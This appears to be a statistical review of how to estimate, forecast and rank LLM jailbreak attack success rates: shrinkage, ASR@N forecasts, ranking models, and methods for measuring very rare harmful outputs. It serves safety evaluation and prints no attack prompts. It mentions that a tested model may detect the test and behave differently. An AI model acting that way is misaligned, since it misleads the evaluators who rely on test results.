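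Some testers want to know how many attempts it takes to reach a given ASR. Solving SABER's formula for N gives

N = n · [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − target)]^(1/α).

With 200 attempts per request and a target of 95%, the forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good forecasts, but none extends far beyond the 200 attempts in the data. Longer forecasts depend on the power 1/α, so they are very sensitive to the estimate of α when α is small. Halving the share of clean requests takes 23 times as many attempts if α is 0.22, but 11 times as many if α is 0.29, the maximum-likelihood estimate from the same counts.

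### Fitting a curve or fitting the rates

Another way to forecast ASR@N is to plot it for small N and extend the curve. Earlier jailbreaking studies found that −log(ASR@N) often falls as a power of N, which is a straight line on log-log axes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that this is puzzling, because for a single request with rate p, −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) is close to (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. They confirmed the exponential fall on 159 jailbreaking prompts and 128 mathematics problems.

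The power law comes from averaging over requests. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of rates near zero is close to C · p^(b−1), then −log(ASR@N) approaches C · Γ(b) · N^(−b) as N grows. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in N implies such a density. The beta prior is one example, with b equal to α. The chance that a given request has resisted every attempt falls quickly once N passes 1/p, but requests with smaller rates make the average fall more slowly. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data. Its ASR rose faster than any power law allows, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every prompt succeeded within the attempts available, so the set had no tail of prompts that were nearly impossible to jailbreak.

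With a finite set of requests, the power law must eventually stop holding. If the hardest request has a rate of 0.1%, then after 10,000 attempts it has less than a one in 20,000 chance of having produced no harmful output, and the curve drops exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which made about 10,000 attempts on each of 400 prompts, finds no fixed power law and attributes an apparent switch to exponential behaviour to the hardest prompts in the set. A fitted exponent therefore describes a large population of similar requests better than it forecasts the last few successes in a particular test set.

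Researchers disagree about how to estimate the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the rates instead of a line to the curve. They couldn't measure rates below 1/n, so they required the distribution to put the same share of requests below 1/n as had no hits. On simulated data, this reduced the relative error of the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, agree that fitting a line is a poor method. All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the line can predict success rates above 100%. But they found that Schaeffer and colleagues' method consistently underestimates success over many attempts.

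Their explanation is that the older method sorts raw proportions into bins and puts too much weight near zero. This is plausible, because a request with a rate of exactly 1/n has about a 37% chance of no hits in n attempts, so it may land in the lowest bin by luck. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model to the counts, as SABER does. In a simulation with 64 problems, four attempts per problem and rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error at 1,000 attempts was 0.030 for the binned fit and 0.000017 for the beta-binomial, or typical errors of about 17 and 0.4 percentage points. The simulation favoured the beta-binomial, since an even spread is a beta distribution.

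Kazdan and colleagues also tested their method on real results from coding, mathematics and jailbreaking, using 10,000 attempts per problem as the truth. Its forecasts were the closest across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the competing methods'. Part of the gain may come from how they allocated attempts. Their method always tries the problem with the fewest hits so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts, while the competing methods gave every problem the same number of attempts. They say that on their datasets they could hardly separate the benefit of this rule from that of the beta-binomial fit.

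The reason for concentrating on hard requests is that easy ones will yield a hit in any case. If we knew the rates and used raw proportions in the formula, the best number of attempts on a request would be roughly proportional to

√(p · (1 − p)^(2N−1)),

which is largest at p = 1/(2N), or 0.05% for N = 1,000. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that unequal numbers of attempts increased SABER's error, but they assigned the numbers at random. Kazdan and colleagues send the extra attempts where the counts are least informative. Their rule looks only at recorded results, so a likelihood fit remains valid. It gains little when most requests are hard, as in the 100-category example, because there are few easy ones to take attempts from.

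The rule helps most when some requests are impossible. In one simulation, half the problems had a success rate of 30% and half a rate of zero, so the true share solved could never exceed 50%. With equal allocation, the beta-binomial model overpredicted success because it treated too many impossible problems as merely hard. Extra attempts on the unsolved half corrected this error much faster.

Zero-inflated models, the other remedy, have been tested on red-team counts by at least two groups, as well as in the microbiome studies. Kazdan and colleagues added a group of requests with a zero success rate to their beta distribution and applied the model to the jailbreaking data, but they show its errors only as plotted curves. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) fitted a similar model by the method of moments to 100 attempts per request and reports that it broke down because some requests succeeded almost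 every time and many others rarely or never. Neither result establishes whether the requests assigned a zero rate could never succeed. Kazdan and colleagues' reference data can't settle that either, because 10,000 attempts are too few to resolve rates below one in 10,000. Measuring those rates requires a different way of sampling outputs.

### Many different requests

ASR@N describes an attacker who keeps trying the same request, but a company may also want to know the chance of a hit when its users send many different ones. If each attempt is a new request drawn at random from the same population, its chance of a hit is the average rate m, and the chance of at least one hit in N attempts is 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ. In the 100-category example, 200 attempts spread at random over new categories have a 90% chance of producing a hit, while the beta prior gives only a 42% chance for 200 attempts on one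 random category. The 90% figure doesn't depend on the spread of rates, so the raw overall rate is enough to calculate it, provided that the test includes enough hits to estimate that rate.

If a few very dangerous queries account for most of the average rate, a small test may miss them all. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous queries they saw. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score, plotted against that score, is roughly a straight line for high scores. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the highest probability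 among many more queries.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the queries. Their forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the misses must have been very large. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. They also predicted the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one response. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten for their forecast and 2.5 for the log-normal.

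These forecasts assume that the test queries and later ones come from the same distribution, and that the top ten scores already follow the extreme-value pattern. The strongest assumption in the beta formula for ASR@N is instead about the smallest rates. A model could fit the smallest rates well and the largest badly, so success at predicting repeated attempts is no evidence that a method can predict the worst of many new queries.

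The method also needs much finer measurements than red-team counts provide. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model, which can measure rates far too small to observe by sampling. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated the probabilities from 100 or 500 responses per query, and the average error was 0.17 powers of ten. With 20 attempts per category, the ten highest raw proportions in the 100-category example would be one of 25%, three of 10% and six of 5%, and a line fitted to them would mostly reflect chance.

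Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, avoid assuming any shape for the rates. For each prompt, they predict a lower bound on how many responses the model will give before its first unsafe one, and they aim for the bound to hold 90% of the time. They train a second model to predict this count from the prompt, then test its predictions on other prompts and adjust them until the bound fails for an estimated 10% of prompts at most. A prompt that produces no unsafe response before its attempts run out still counts, like a patient who is alive at the end of a medical study.

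They tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings from a public dataset. A small Llama model completed each one, and a classifier flagged toxic completions. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested, and larger budgets allowed higher bounds. Unlike the beta-binomial forecasts, the guarantee doesn't require responses to the same prompt to be independent. It does require the prompts to be random draws from a stable population, and the tester must set the number of attempts on each calibration prompt without looking at the responses. Kazdan and colleagues' rule of pursuing the requests with the fewest hits would therefore invalidate the guarantee.

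A bound that holds 90% of the time can still allow a high failure rate. If responses are independent, a model with a failure rate of about 0.105/L has a 90% chance of giving L safe responses in a row, so a bound of 100 responses is compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000. The 90% is also an average over prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that a tester can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and expect the same coverage among them, though someone looking for safe categories would want to select prompts this way.

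## Does shrinkage rank models better?

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if every model gets the same number of attempts and the same beta(α, β) prior. The posterior mean after x hits in n attempts is (α + x)/(α + β + n). Since α, β and n are the same for every model, the estimate rises with x, just as the raw proportion does, and models with equal counts stay tied.

### Equal attempts give the same order

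This result doesn't depend on the beta prior. Under any prior, a higher count out of the same number of attempts never lowers the posterior mean. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) proves that, for yes-or-no observations, ordering units by their observed outcomes minimises the chance of ranking a pair in the wrong order when no single rate has positive prior probability. A zero-inflated binomial can add ties, since it gives every unit with at least one hit the same estimate.

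Shrinkage therefore doesn't help with the most common ranking problem, counts that are too small. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, and a tester makes 500 attempts on each. The worse model will show more failures 77% of the time, the same number 10% of the time, and fewer 13% of the time. Shrinking both rates towards a common mean doesn't change these percentages. Reducing the chance that the worse model shows fewer failures to 5% would take about 1,400 attempts per model.

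### When the order changes

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of models that had different numbers of attempts. Suppose that failure rates vary across models as they did across the 100 categories, so that the prior fitted by moments applies (α = 0.22 and β = 18.95). A model with no hits in 10 attempts then gets an estimate of 0.76%, and a model with one hit in 200 gets 0.56%. The raw proportions, 0% and 0.5%, rank them in the opposite order. Ten attempts without a hit are weak evidence of safety, so the first model's estimate stays closer to the average of 1.15%.

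Shrinkage can also change the order of two models that take exactly the same test, if some categories have fewer attempts than others. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in one category and 10 in another, and scores each model by the plain average of its two category rates. Model A has no hits in 100 and one in 10, for a raw score of 5%. Model B has eight hits in 100 and none in 10, for a raw score of 4%. With the same prior for both categories, the shrunken scores are 2.2% for A and 3.8% for B. A's single hit added five percentage points to its raw score because that category had only 10 attempts, and shrinkage reduces the influence of such a hit.

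Testers sometimes give the models different mixes of prompt categories. If role-play prompts succeed 5% of the time and all others 0.5%, a model that gets half role-play will have an average raw rate of 2.75%, while an equally safe model that gets one-tenth role-play will have 0.95%. Shrinking the two overall rates wouldn't fix this. The tester has to estimate each category separately and average the results with the same weights for both models. Shrinkage helps here by making the estimates for sparse categories less erratic.

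The tester can also shrink models towards different targets, such as each developer's average. If two models have equal attempts and the same α + β, the one with one hit fewer can still rank as worse. This happens when its target is higher than the other model's by more than 1/(α + β), which is 5.2 percentage points in the example. Because the target can outweigh a model's own results, the tester needs good evidence for it.

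### The best order depends on the decision

Even with an agreed prior, there may be no single correct ranking. The table compares the model with no hits in 10 attempts and the model with one hit in 200 by several criteria.

| Criterion | 0 hits in 10 | 1 hit in 200 | Model that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion | 0% | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Posterior mean | 0.76% | 0.56% | 0 in 10 |
| Chance of having the higher rate of the two | 34% | 66% | 1 in 200 |
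| Chance that the rate is above 0.1% | 50% | 88% | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that the rate is above 1% | 21% | 16% | 0 in 10 |
| Chance that the rate is above 5% | 3% | under 0.01% | 0 in 10 |

The model with 10 clean attempts probably has a very low rate, but there is a small chance that its rate is several percent, which raises its posterior mean. The model with a hit is more likely to be the worse one, but the model with only 10 attempts is the bigger concern for someone who wants to keep models with a 5% failure rate off the market.

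Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Invidious Comparisons*, prove that ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the probability of belonging to the top group if noise is normally distributed and every unit's measurements are equally noisy. With unequal noise, the orders can differ, and in their simulations of this case, ranking by probability identified slightly more of the units that truly belonged to the top group.

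They also warn against ranking by p-values, which measure the evidence that a unit differs from some baseline. A heavily tested model that is slightly worse than average can have a smaller p-value than a much worse model with few attempts. In a simulation based on teachers' test-score data from Los Angeles, Gu and Koenker tried to find the weakest 1% of teachers. They found 37% of them by ranking on p-values, 70% by ranking on raw estimates, and only slightly more, 73%, by ranking on shrunken estimates.

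A tester who wants a full ranking could use expected ranks. A model's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other model is safer. Expected ranks minimise the expected squared error in the ranks if the prior is right. Henderson and Hartman (2025), in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*, aim for a method that depends less on the prior being right. They rank units, such as healthcare providers, by estimated percentiles after adjusting for other variables, and choose the adjustment to minimise an unbiased estimate of the ranking error. In their simulations, this method ranked units more accurately than expected ranks or shrunken estimates did.

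Often the task is to select a few models for repair. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, score a selection rule by its average payoff. In red-teaming, the payoff from repairing model i might be pᵢ − k, where k is the failure rate at which repairing a model is no better or worse than leaving it alone, and the payoff from leaving it alone is zero. If the prior is right, the best rule selects every model whose posterior mean is above k. With k = 0.6%, this rule selects the model with no hits in 10 attempts but not the one with one hit in 200.

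But the prior may be wrong, and Chen and colleagues point out that more accurate estimates don't necessarily lead to better selections. Their method, ASSURE, estimates a selection rule's payoff without relying on the prior. Putting raw estimates into the payoff formula would overstate the payoff, because some units pass the cutoff by luck. ASSURE subtracts a correction for this that depends mainly on the estimates near the cutoff. A tester can then compare rules, including raw proportions, and choose the one with the highest estimated payoff. The method assumes approximately normal noise, which poorly describes zero or one hit in 20, although an appendix extends it to Poisson counts.

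### How many of the worst models are really among the worst?

A tester can also limit false discoveries, which here are selected units that don't belong to the target group. Ranking errors are common even with the right prior. Gu and Koenker consider normal measurements in which the noise has the same variance as the true values. If we select the top tenth, about 53% of the selected units don't belong there. When the variance of the true values is five times that of the noise, the figure is still 30%.

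The red-team example gives a similar result. Suppose its 100 categories were 100 models with 20 attempts each. Under the fitted beta prior, the worst tenth of models have failure rates above 3.5%. A model's chance of being in that group is 3% with no hits, 33% with one, 67% with two and 99% with five. Say we select ten models: the one with five hits, the three with two, and six of the twelve with one. On average, only five of the ten will be in the worst tenth. If we want at most 20% of the selected models to be false discoveries, we can select only two, the model with five hits and one of those with two.

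Gu and Koenker found the same difficulty in data on deaths at 3,230 American dialysis centres. The official ratings give the top grade to 711 centres (22%). Gu and Koenker estimate that if either raw or shrunken rates were used to choose that many centres, 43% of those chosen wouldn't deserve the grade. Limiting false discoveries to 20% reduced the list from 711 to 230. Among the worst 4% of centres, shrinkage lowered the estimated share of false discoveries from 54% to 52%. Only 44% of the centres given the top grade under the probability criterion kept it in the next three-year period.

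### Grades instead of ranks

If the data can't support a full ranking, a report can put models into a few grades and leave those within a grade tied. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) did this for 97 large American employers, grading them by how much less often they contacted Black applicants. The data came from about 84,000 fictitious job applications sent under distinctively white or Black names.

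Their method treats each pair of firms as a bet. Ordering the pair correctly earns λ, ordering it wrongly costs 1, and calling it a tie earns nothing. If π is the probability that one firm discriminates more than the other, ranking it as worse has an expected payoff of λπ − (1 − π), which is positive when

π > 1/(1 + λ).

Kline and colleagues set λ at 0.25, so ranking one firm above another requires a probability above 80% that the order is correct. These pairwise decisions can conflict. For example, firms A and B may be too close to call, and so may B and C, while A is clearly worse than C. The method therefore chooses all the grades together to maximise the total payoff without contradictions.

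Using information about each firm's industry produced four grades, which put an expected 5.2% of pairs of firms in the wrong order. The rank correlation with the true order, defined as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.32, so about 37% of pairs were in the right order and 58% were tied. The grades still separated firms that behaved very differently. The five firms in the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the eleven in the best grade showed very little bias.

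For the 100 models, the same 80% rule gives three grades under the fitted beta prior. A model with one hit has an 89% chance of a higher rate than a model with none, so they get different grades. A model with two hits has only a 73% chance of a higher rate than a model with one, so they share a grade. The model with five hits gets its own grade. But these probabilities depend heavily on the prior. Under the two-rate distribution that fitted the same counts slightly better (0.8% for most models and 15% for a few), a model with one hit has only about a 2.5% chance of a higher rate than a model with none, because the two almost always have the same rate. Before publishing grades, a tester should check whether they change under a different prior.

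### Finding the worst unit

Better evidence for shrinkage comes from clinical trials, where researchers want to know whether a treatment fails in some group of patients. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, simulated trials of 1,000 patients with 25 overlapping subgroups. In one scenario, the treatment failed in only one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients. That subgroup ranked worst in 51% of runs with the standard estimates and in 63% to 67% with the shrunken estimates.

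Shrinkage could change the order because the subgroups ranged from 15% to 80% of the patients. Small subgroups have noisy estimates, so one of them often looks worst by chance, and shrinkage changes those estimates the most. In another simulation, with a continuous outcome, the success rate rose from 70% to between 77% and 90%. Part of that improvement came from adjusting for other patient characteristics, since the standard estimates were unadjusted.

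The setting differs from red-teaming in other ways too. Wolbers and colleagues estimated differences between treated and untreated patients, using survival times or continuous measurements, and each patient belonged to several subgroups. They expect similar results for yes-or-no outcomes but didn't simulate them. Their trials were also informative enough for the estimates to be roughly normal, unlike estimates from counts of zero or one. The shrunken estimates were better for finding the subgroup where the treatment failed than for measuring its effect there, because they made it look somewhat effective when it had no effect.

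Unequal attempts can have the same consequence for red-team counts, as a small calculation shows. Suppose nine models fail 1% of the time and get 20 attempts each, while a tenth fails 5% of the time and gets 200. Raw proportions put the tenth model alone in last place only 45% of the time, because a single hit in 20 attempts gives another model a rate of 5%. Shrunken estimates using the fitted prior put it there 80% of the time. If the worst model instead gets 20 attempts and the others get 200, raw proportions put it there 64% of the time and shrunken estimates 63%. In these examples, shrinkage helps much more when the worst model has been tested heavily.

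### Comparisons that no estimator can repair

All of this assumes that the rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for comparing attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities behind the rates. The second is that the rates are valid measurements of those quantities. Comparing one response per prompt with the best of 392, as in the earlier example, fails the first condition, much like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Even when both models get the same number of attempts per request, a ranking applies only to that number, since the order may reverse as attempts increase.

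Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the second condition with two systems that each give a harmful response half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes, so the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Neither more attempts nor shrinkage would correct the order, and nobody could detect the problem from the counts, because two systems with true rates of 46% and 60% and a perfect judge would produce the same data.

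The prompts can also make a comparison invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked about the subscription model of adult websites. They also judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities called for an answer that would clearly violate the policy being tested. A model that helpfully answers the other nine would look less safe than one that refuses them. A better estimate of the success rate would only measure more precisely how willing the model is to answer such prompts, so the tester has to replace them.

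### Is it fair to borrow a score?

A developer might object to shrinkage for a different reason, which is that a little-tested model gets much of its score from other companies' models. With 10 attempts and the fitted prior, the model's own results get 34% of the weight and the average of the other models gets 66%. This can hurt a safe new model's ranking. Suppose its true failure rate is 0.1% and it gets 10 attempts, while a rival with a rate of 0.5% gets 200. Raw proportions rank the new model as safer 63% of the time and usually tie the two otherwise. Shrunken estimates rank it as less safe 74% of the time.

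The objection is strongest for unusual models, whose estimates shrinkage can make worse. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of empirical Bayes in economics, give a formula for how unusual a unit must be before this happens. Write σ² for the noise variance and τ² for the variance of the true values. Shrinkage then makes the expected squared error larger for any unit whose true value is more than

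√(2 + σ²/τ²)

standard deviations from the mean. If the noise and the real variation are equally large, the limit is about 1.7 standard deviations.

Raw proportions can also be unfair, because they reward a lack of testing. Suppose the newcomer instead fails 5% of the time, ten times as often as its rival. It still has a 60% chance of no failures in 10 attempts, and raw proportions rank it as the safer model 38% of the time, compared with 16% for shrunken estimates. For a buyer choosing among many models, avoiding such errors may matter more than accuracy for any single developer. Hull and Kolesár note that New York City's public schools already publish empirical Bayes measures of school quality to help parents choose.

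More testing answers the objection better than a different formula would. After 11 more clean attempts, the model with no failures in 10 attempts would have a lower estimate than the model with one in 200. Developers of safe models therefore have a reason to ask for more testing, but developers of unsafe models have a reason to avoid it, because a model with a 25% failure rate would get an average estimate of 9% after 10 attempts and 23% after 200. Whoever publishes the ranking should therefore set a minimum number of attempts.

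## What can be learned when almost every count is zero?

In the example with 100 categories, 23 hits determined the prior. A safer model might produce no hits in the same 2,000 attempts. Pooling the categories would then add much less, because no category would have hits that could inform the estimates for the others.

### Fitting a prior to zeros

Under any prior, the chance that a category produces no harmful outputs in 20 attempts is the average of (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 1 only if every rate is exactly zero. When every count is zero, maximum likelihood therefore puts the whole prior at zero, whether the tester fits a zero-inflated model or a distribution of any shape. (A beta distribution can only approach this limit, as α shrinks towards zero.) The estimate for every category is then 0%, the same as the raw proportion, but with no uncertainty, because no data can update a prior that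 allows only zero. Matching moments also fails, because the mean and variance of the counts are both zero and the ratio R is undefined.

A few scattered hits help little. The method of moments can't estimate how much the rates differ between categories unless at least one category has two or more hits, because counts of only zero and one vary about as much as a single shared rate would predict, or less.

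A tester can avoid an estimate of zero by choosing the prior in advance. The table compares the raw proportion with estimates from two common default priors, with the 2,000 attempts pooled as one sample. The Jeffreys prior favours rates near 0 and 1 more than the uniform prior does.

| Method | Estimate after 0 hits in 2,000 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion, exact limit | 0% | 0.15% |
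| Uniform prior (α = β = 1) | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Jeffreys prior (α = β = 0.5) | 0.025% | 0.10% |

With no hits in 2,000 trials, the posterior mean is α/(α + β + 2,000), which is close to α/2,000. Halving α halves the estimate, so the point estimate comes mostly from the prior. The upper limit changes less and is the better number to report.

The exact limit does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.15%, because a statement about the rate's probability requires a prior. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same limit for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, stresses that it is not a posterior probability. A uniform prior happens to give almost the same number here.

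The limit also applies only to the average rate across the 100 categories. If one category had a rate of 13.9% and the other 99 never failed, all 2,000 attempts would still be clean 5% of the time. That category's own 20 attempts give the same limit of 13.9%, so pooling does not tighten the limit for any single category. Even less is known about untested categories. If 1% of all possible categories always fail and the rest never do, the average rate is 1%, but a random selection of 100 has a 37% chance of missing every failing category.

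### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Often the question is whether a model is acceptable or has, say, twice the acceptable failure rate. Kaur compares two such rates with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed result at the higher rate p₁ divided by its probability at the lower rate p₀. After n clean attempts the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 after 520 clean prompts, the number in the public test set AdvBench. That would lower a starting probability of 50% for the higher rate to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut the odds by a factor of ten, but the 20 attempts in a single category would cut them by only about 10%.

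Turning the formula round gives a boundary. If the lower rate is r times the higher one, n clean attempts can cut the odds to a fraction τ only when the higher rate is above roughly

−ln τ / [n(1 − r)].

Kaur assumes that a tester can make at most 100,000 independent attempts. For rates below about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 attempts, that many attempts cannot even halve the odds of a given rate relative to half that rate. Comparing the given rate with zero instead would only halve this limit. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for harms rarer than this and rely on other evidence.

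Kaur also checked these calculations against eight public test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of them are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would show no failures less than 5% of the time. None is large enough to do the same for a 0.1% failure rate, at which a model would pass 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time and 2,100 prompts 12% of the time. Comparing two models is harder. If one failed on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference in only 15% to 59% of tests, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

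These results concern only the size of the suites, because Kaur assumes the failure rates and treats the prompts as independent. Two of the eight suites don't test for harmful answers. One measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

Kaur concludes that, when comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five failures. If the lower rate is always half the higher, one failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%, and below 0.13% it is stronger evidence than a clean run. So a clean run outweighs an opposing failure only when the higher rate is between those two values.

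An attack that works mainly on unsafe models can provide more evidence than a longer test, but the tester has to know how often it works on them. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, running the same attack on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on such a model and 1% of the time on an acceptable one. Twenty attempts with no harmful output then reduce the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of about 70. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Even with a control, testers can overestimate the strength of the evidence from a clean result if the tested model detects the test and behaves differently.

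### Borrowing from earlier models

Earlier models are an obvious source for the prior odds. Kaur considers a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the prior odds that the model is unsafe are even, a clean test would have to reduce them a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts when the harmful-output rate is 1% for an unsafe model and 0.5% for an acceptable one. If nine out of ten comparable models had turned out to be acceptable, the prior odds would be one to nine and 478 prompts would be enough.

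Earlier counts can also supply a prior for the categories. Suppose an older version of the model produced the 23 hits in the example and the new version produced none. With the old prior, fitted by moments, every category gets an estimate of 0.56%, so the average is also 0.56%, nearly four times the upper limit that the new attempts support. Under the old prior, each category has an 85% chance of producing no hits, so the chance that all 100 produce none is less than one in ten million. The new version clearly differs from the old one. A borrowed prior should therefore be checked against all the new counts together, because a tester who looked at the categories one by one would see nothing unusual.

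A common compromise is to count each old attempt as a fraction of a new one. At full weight, the two versions together have 23 hits in 4,000 attempts, or 0.58%. At a tenth weight, the estimate is 0.10%, and at a hundredth, it is 0.011%. Choosing this fraction matters as much as choosing α did.

The opposite and more dangerous mistake is to let the old version's strong record hide a new problem. If the old version had no hits in 10,000 attempts and the new one has three in 100, adding both sets of counts to a uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.04%, compared with 3% from the new attempts alone.

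The same model can give different results in two rounds of testing. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, tested language models that control simulated robots and counted the runs in which they commanded two robots to come too close. In the first round, this happened in 9 of 40 runs without an attack. In a later round it happened in 1 of 32, though the recorded model, settings and system prompt were the same. If the first rate had still applied, the chance of one or fewer events would have been 0.3%. Singh could not identify the cause.

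It is safer to use earlier results to choose where to make more attempts. If the choice is wrong, the tester wastes some attempts but does not bias the new raw proportions.

### Making rare failures common enough to measure

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid a particular security flaw when writing code. Both the original and the retrained model typically produced no flaw in 2,000 attempts, so the researchers couldn't tell from these counts whether the training had helped. Measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts. Several newer methods need fewer attempts because they make failures more frequent and then correct for the change.

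Importance sampling, the method that Angell and colleagues used to estimate very low rates, counts each harmful response from a less safe version of the model in proportion to how likely the original was to write it:

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ (probability under the original / probability under the altered version),

where the sum runs over the harmful responses among k samples. If 50 of 500 responses are harmful and each is 500 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/500, or 0.02%.

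Angell and colleagues compared this method with 10,000 direct samples per query. They report similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimates of rates near 0.01% from only 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no hits 95% of the time. But the comparison left out queries with no hits in the 10,000 direct samples, so it could not check their smallest estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² mentioned earlier.

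Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They note that earlier methods need examples of the rare event to construct the altered model, which is difficult if nobody has seen one. Their method instead adjusts a copy of the model using a signal related to the event. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events, the appearance of particular tokens, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That precision is useful for such rare events, but a program can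 check whether these events occurred, whereas harmful responses are harder to define and recognise.

Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the original model. It generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones. It then copies responses in thinly populated groups, which may include those heading towards harm, and drops some from crowded groups. Each response carries a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, although poor grouping makes it less precise.

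Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts. Averaged over 40 runs of 14,336 responses, the best versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference rate, while importance sampling was 35% too high. This difference is not convincing, because the reference rate came from about 13 hits in a million responses. The standard deviation between runs is more informative. It was 0.0020 percentage points for the best version, about 0.0029 for direct sampling and 0.0037 for importance sampling. In terms of variance, the best version was therefore only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A single run was still very unreliable, because the standard deviation exceeded the true rate of about 0.0012%.

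They also estimated harmful-response rates for Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 responses per run. In three categories of harm, with reference rates from 0.25% to 3.8%, the weighted ensemble's average error was 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling. But at the two higher rates, direct sampling with the same number of responses would have varied no more than the weighted ensemble did. The ensemble varied less only at the 0.25% rate, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points compared with 0.16 for direct sampling, though this result comes from only five runs.

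Weighted ensemble samples can also give accurate estimates when reused after the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues reused their old samples after lowering the threshold at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the reference rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. The importance-sampling estimate was then 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The estimates from weighted ensembles that used the model's internal data were within about 2% of the new reference rate.

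Extrapolation uses a related model that is less safe than the original. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the two models' token probabilities in different proportions and measured the failure rate in blends where failures were frequent enough to count. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate.

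Pernice and Aranguri selected harmful requests to which Qwen 3 4B had given no harmful answer in 100 attempts, and tried to tell which of them would yield one within 100,000. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts. This shows that extrapolation can rank requests with zero counts by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. It also beat importance sampling, though Pernice and Aranguri drew those samples from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

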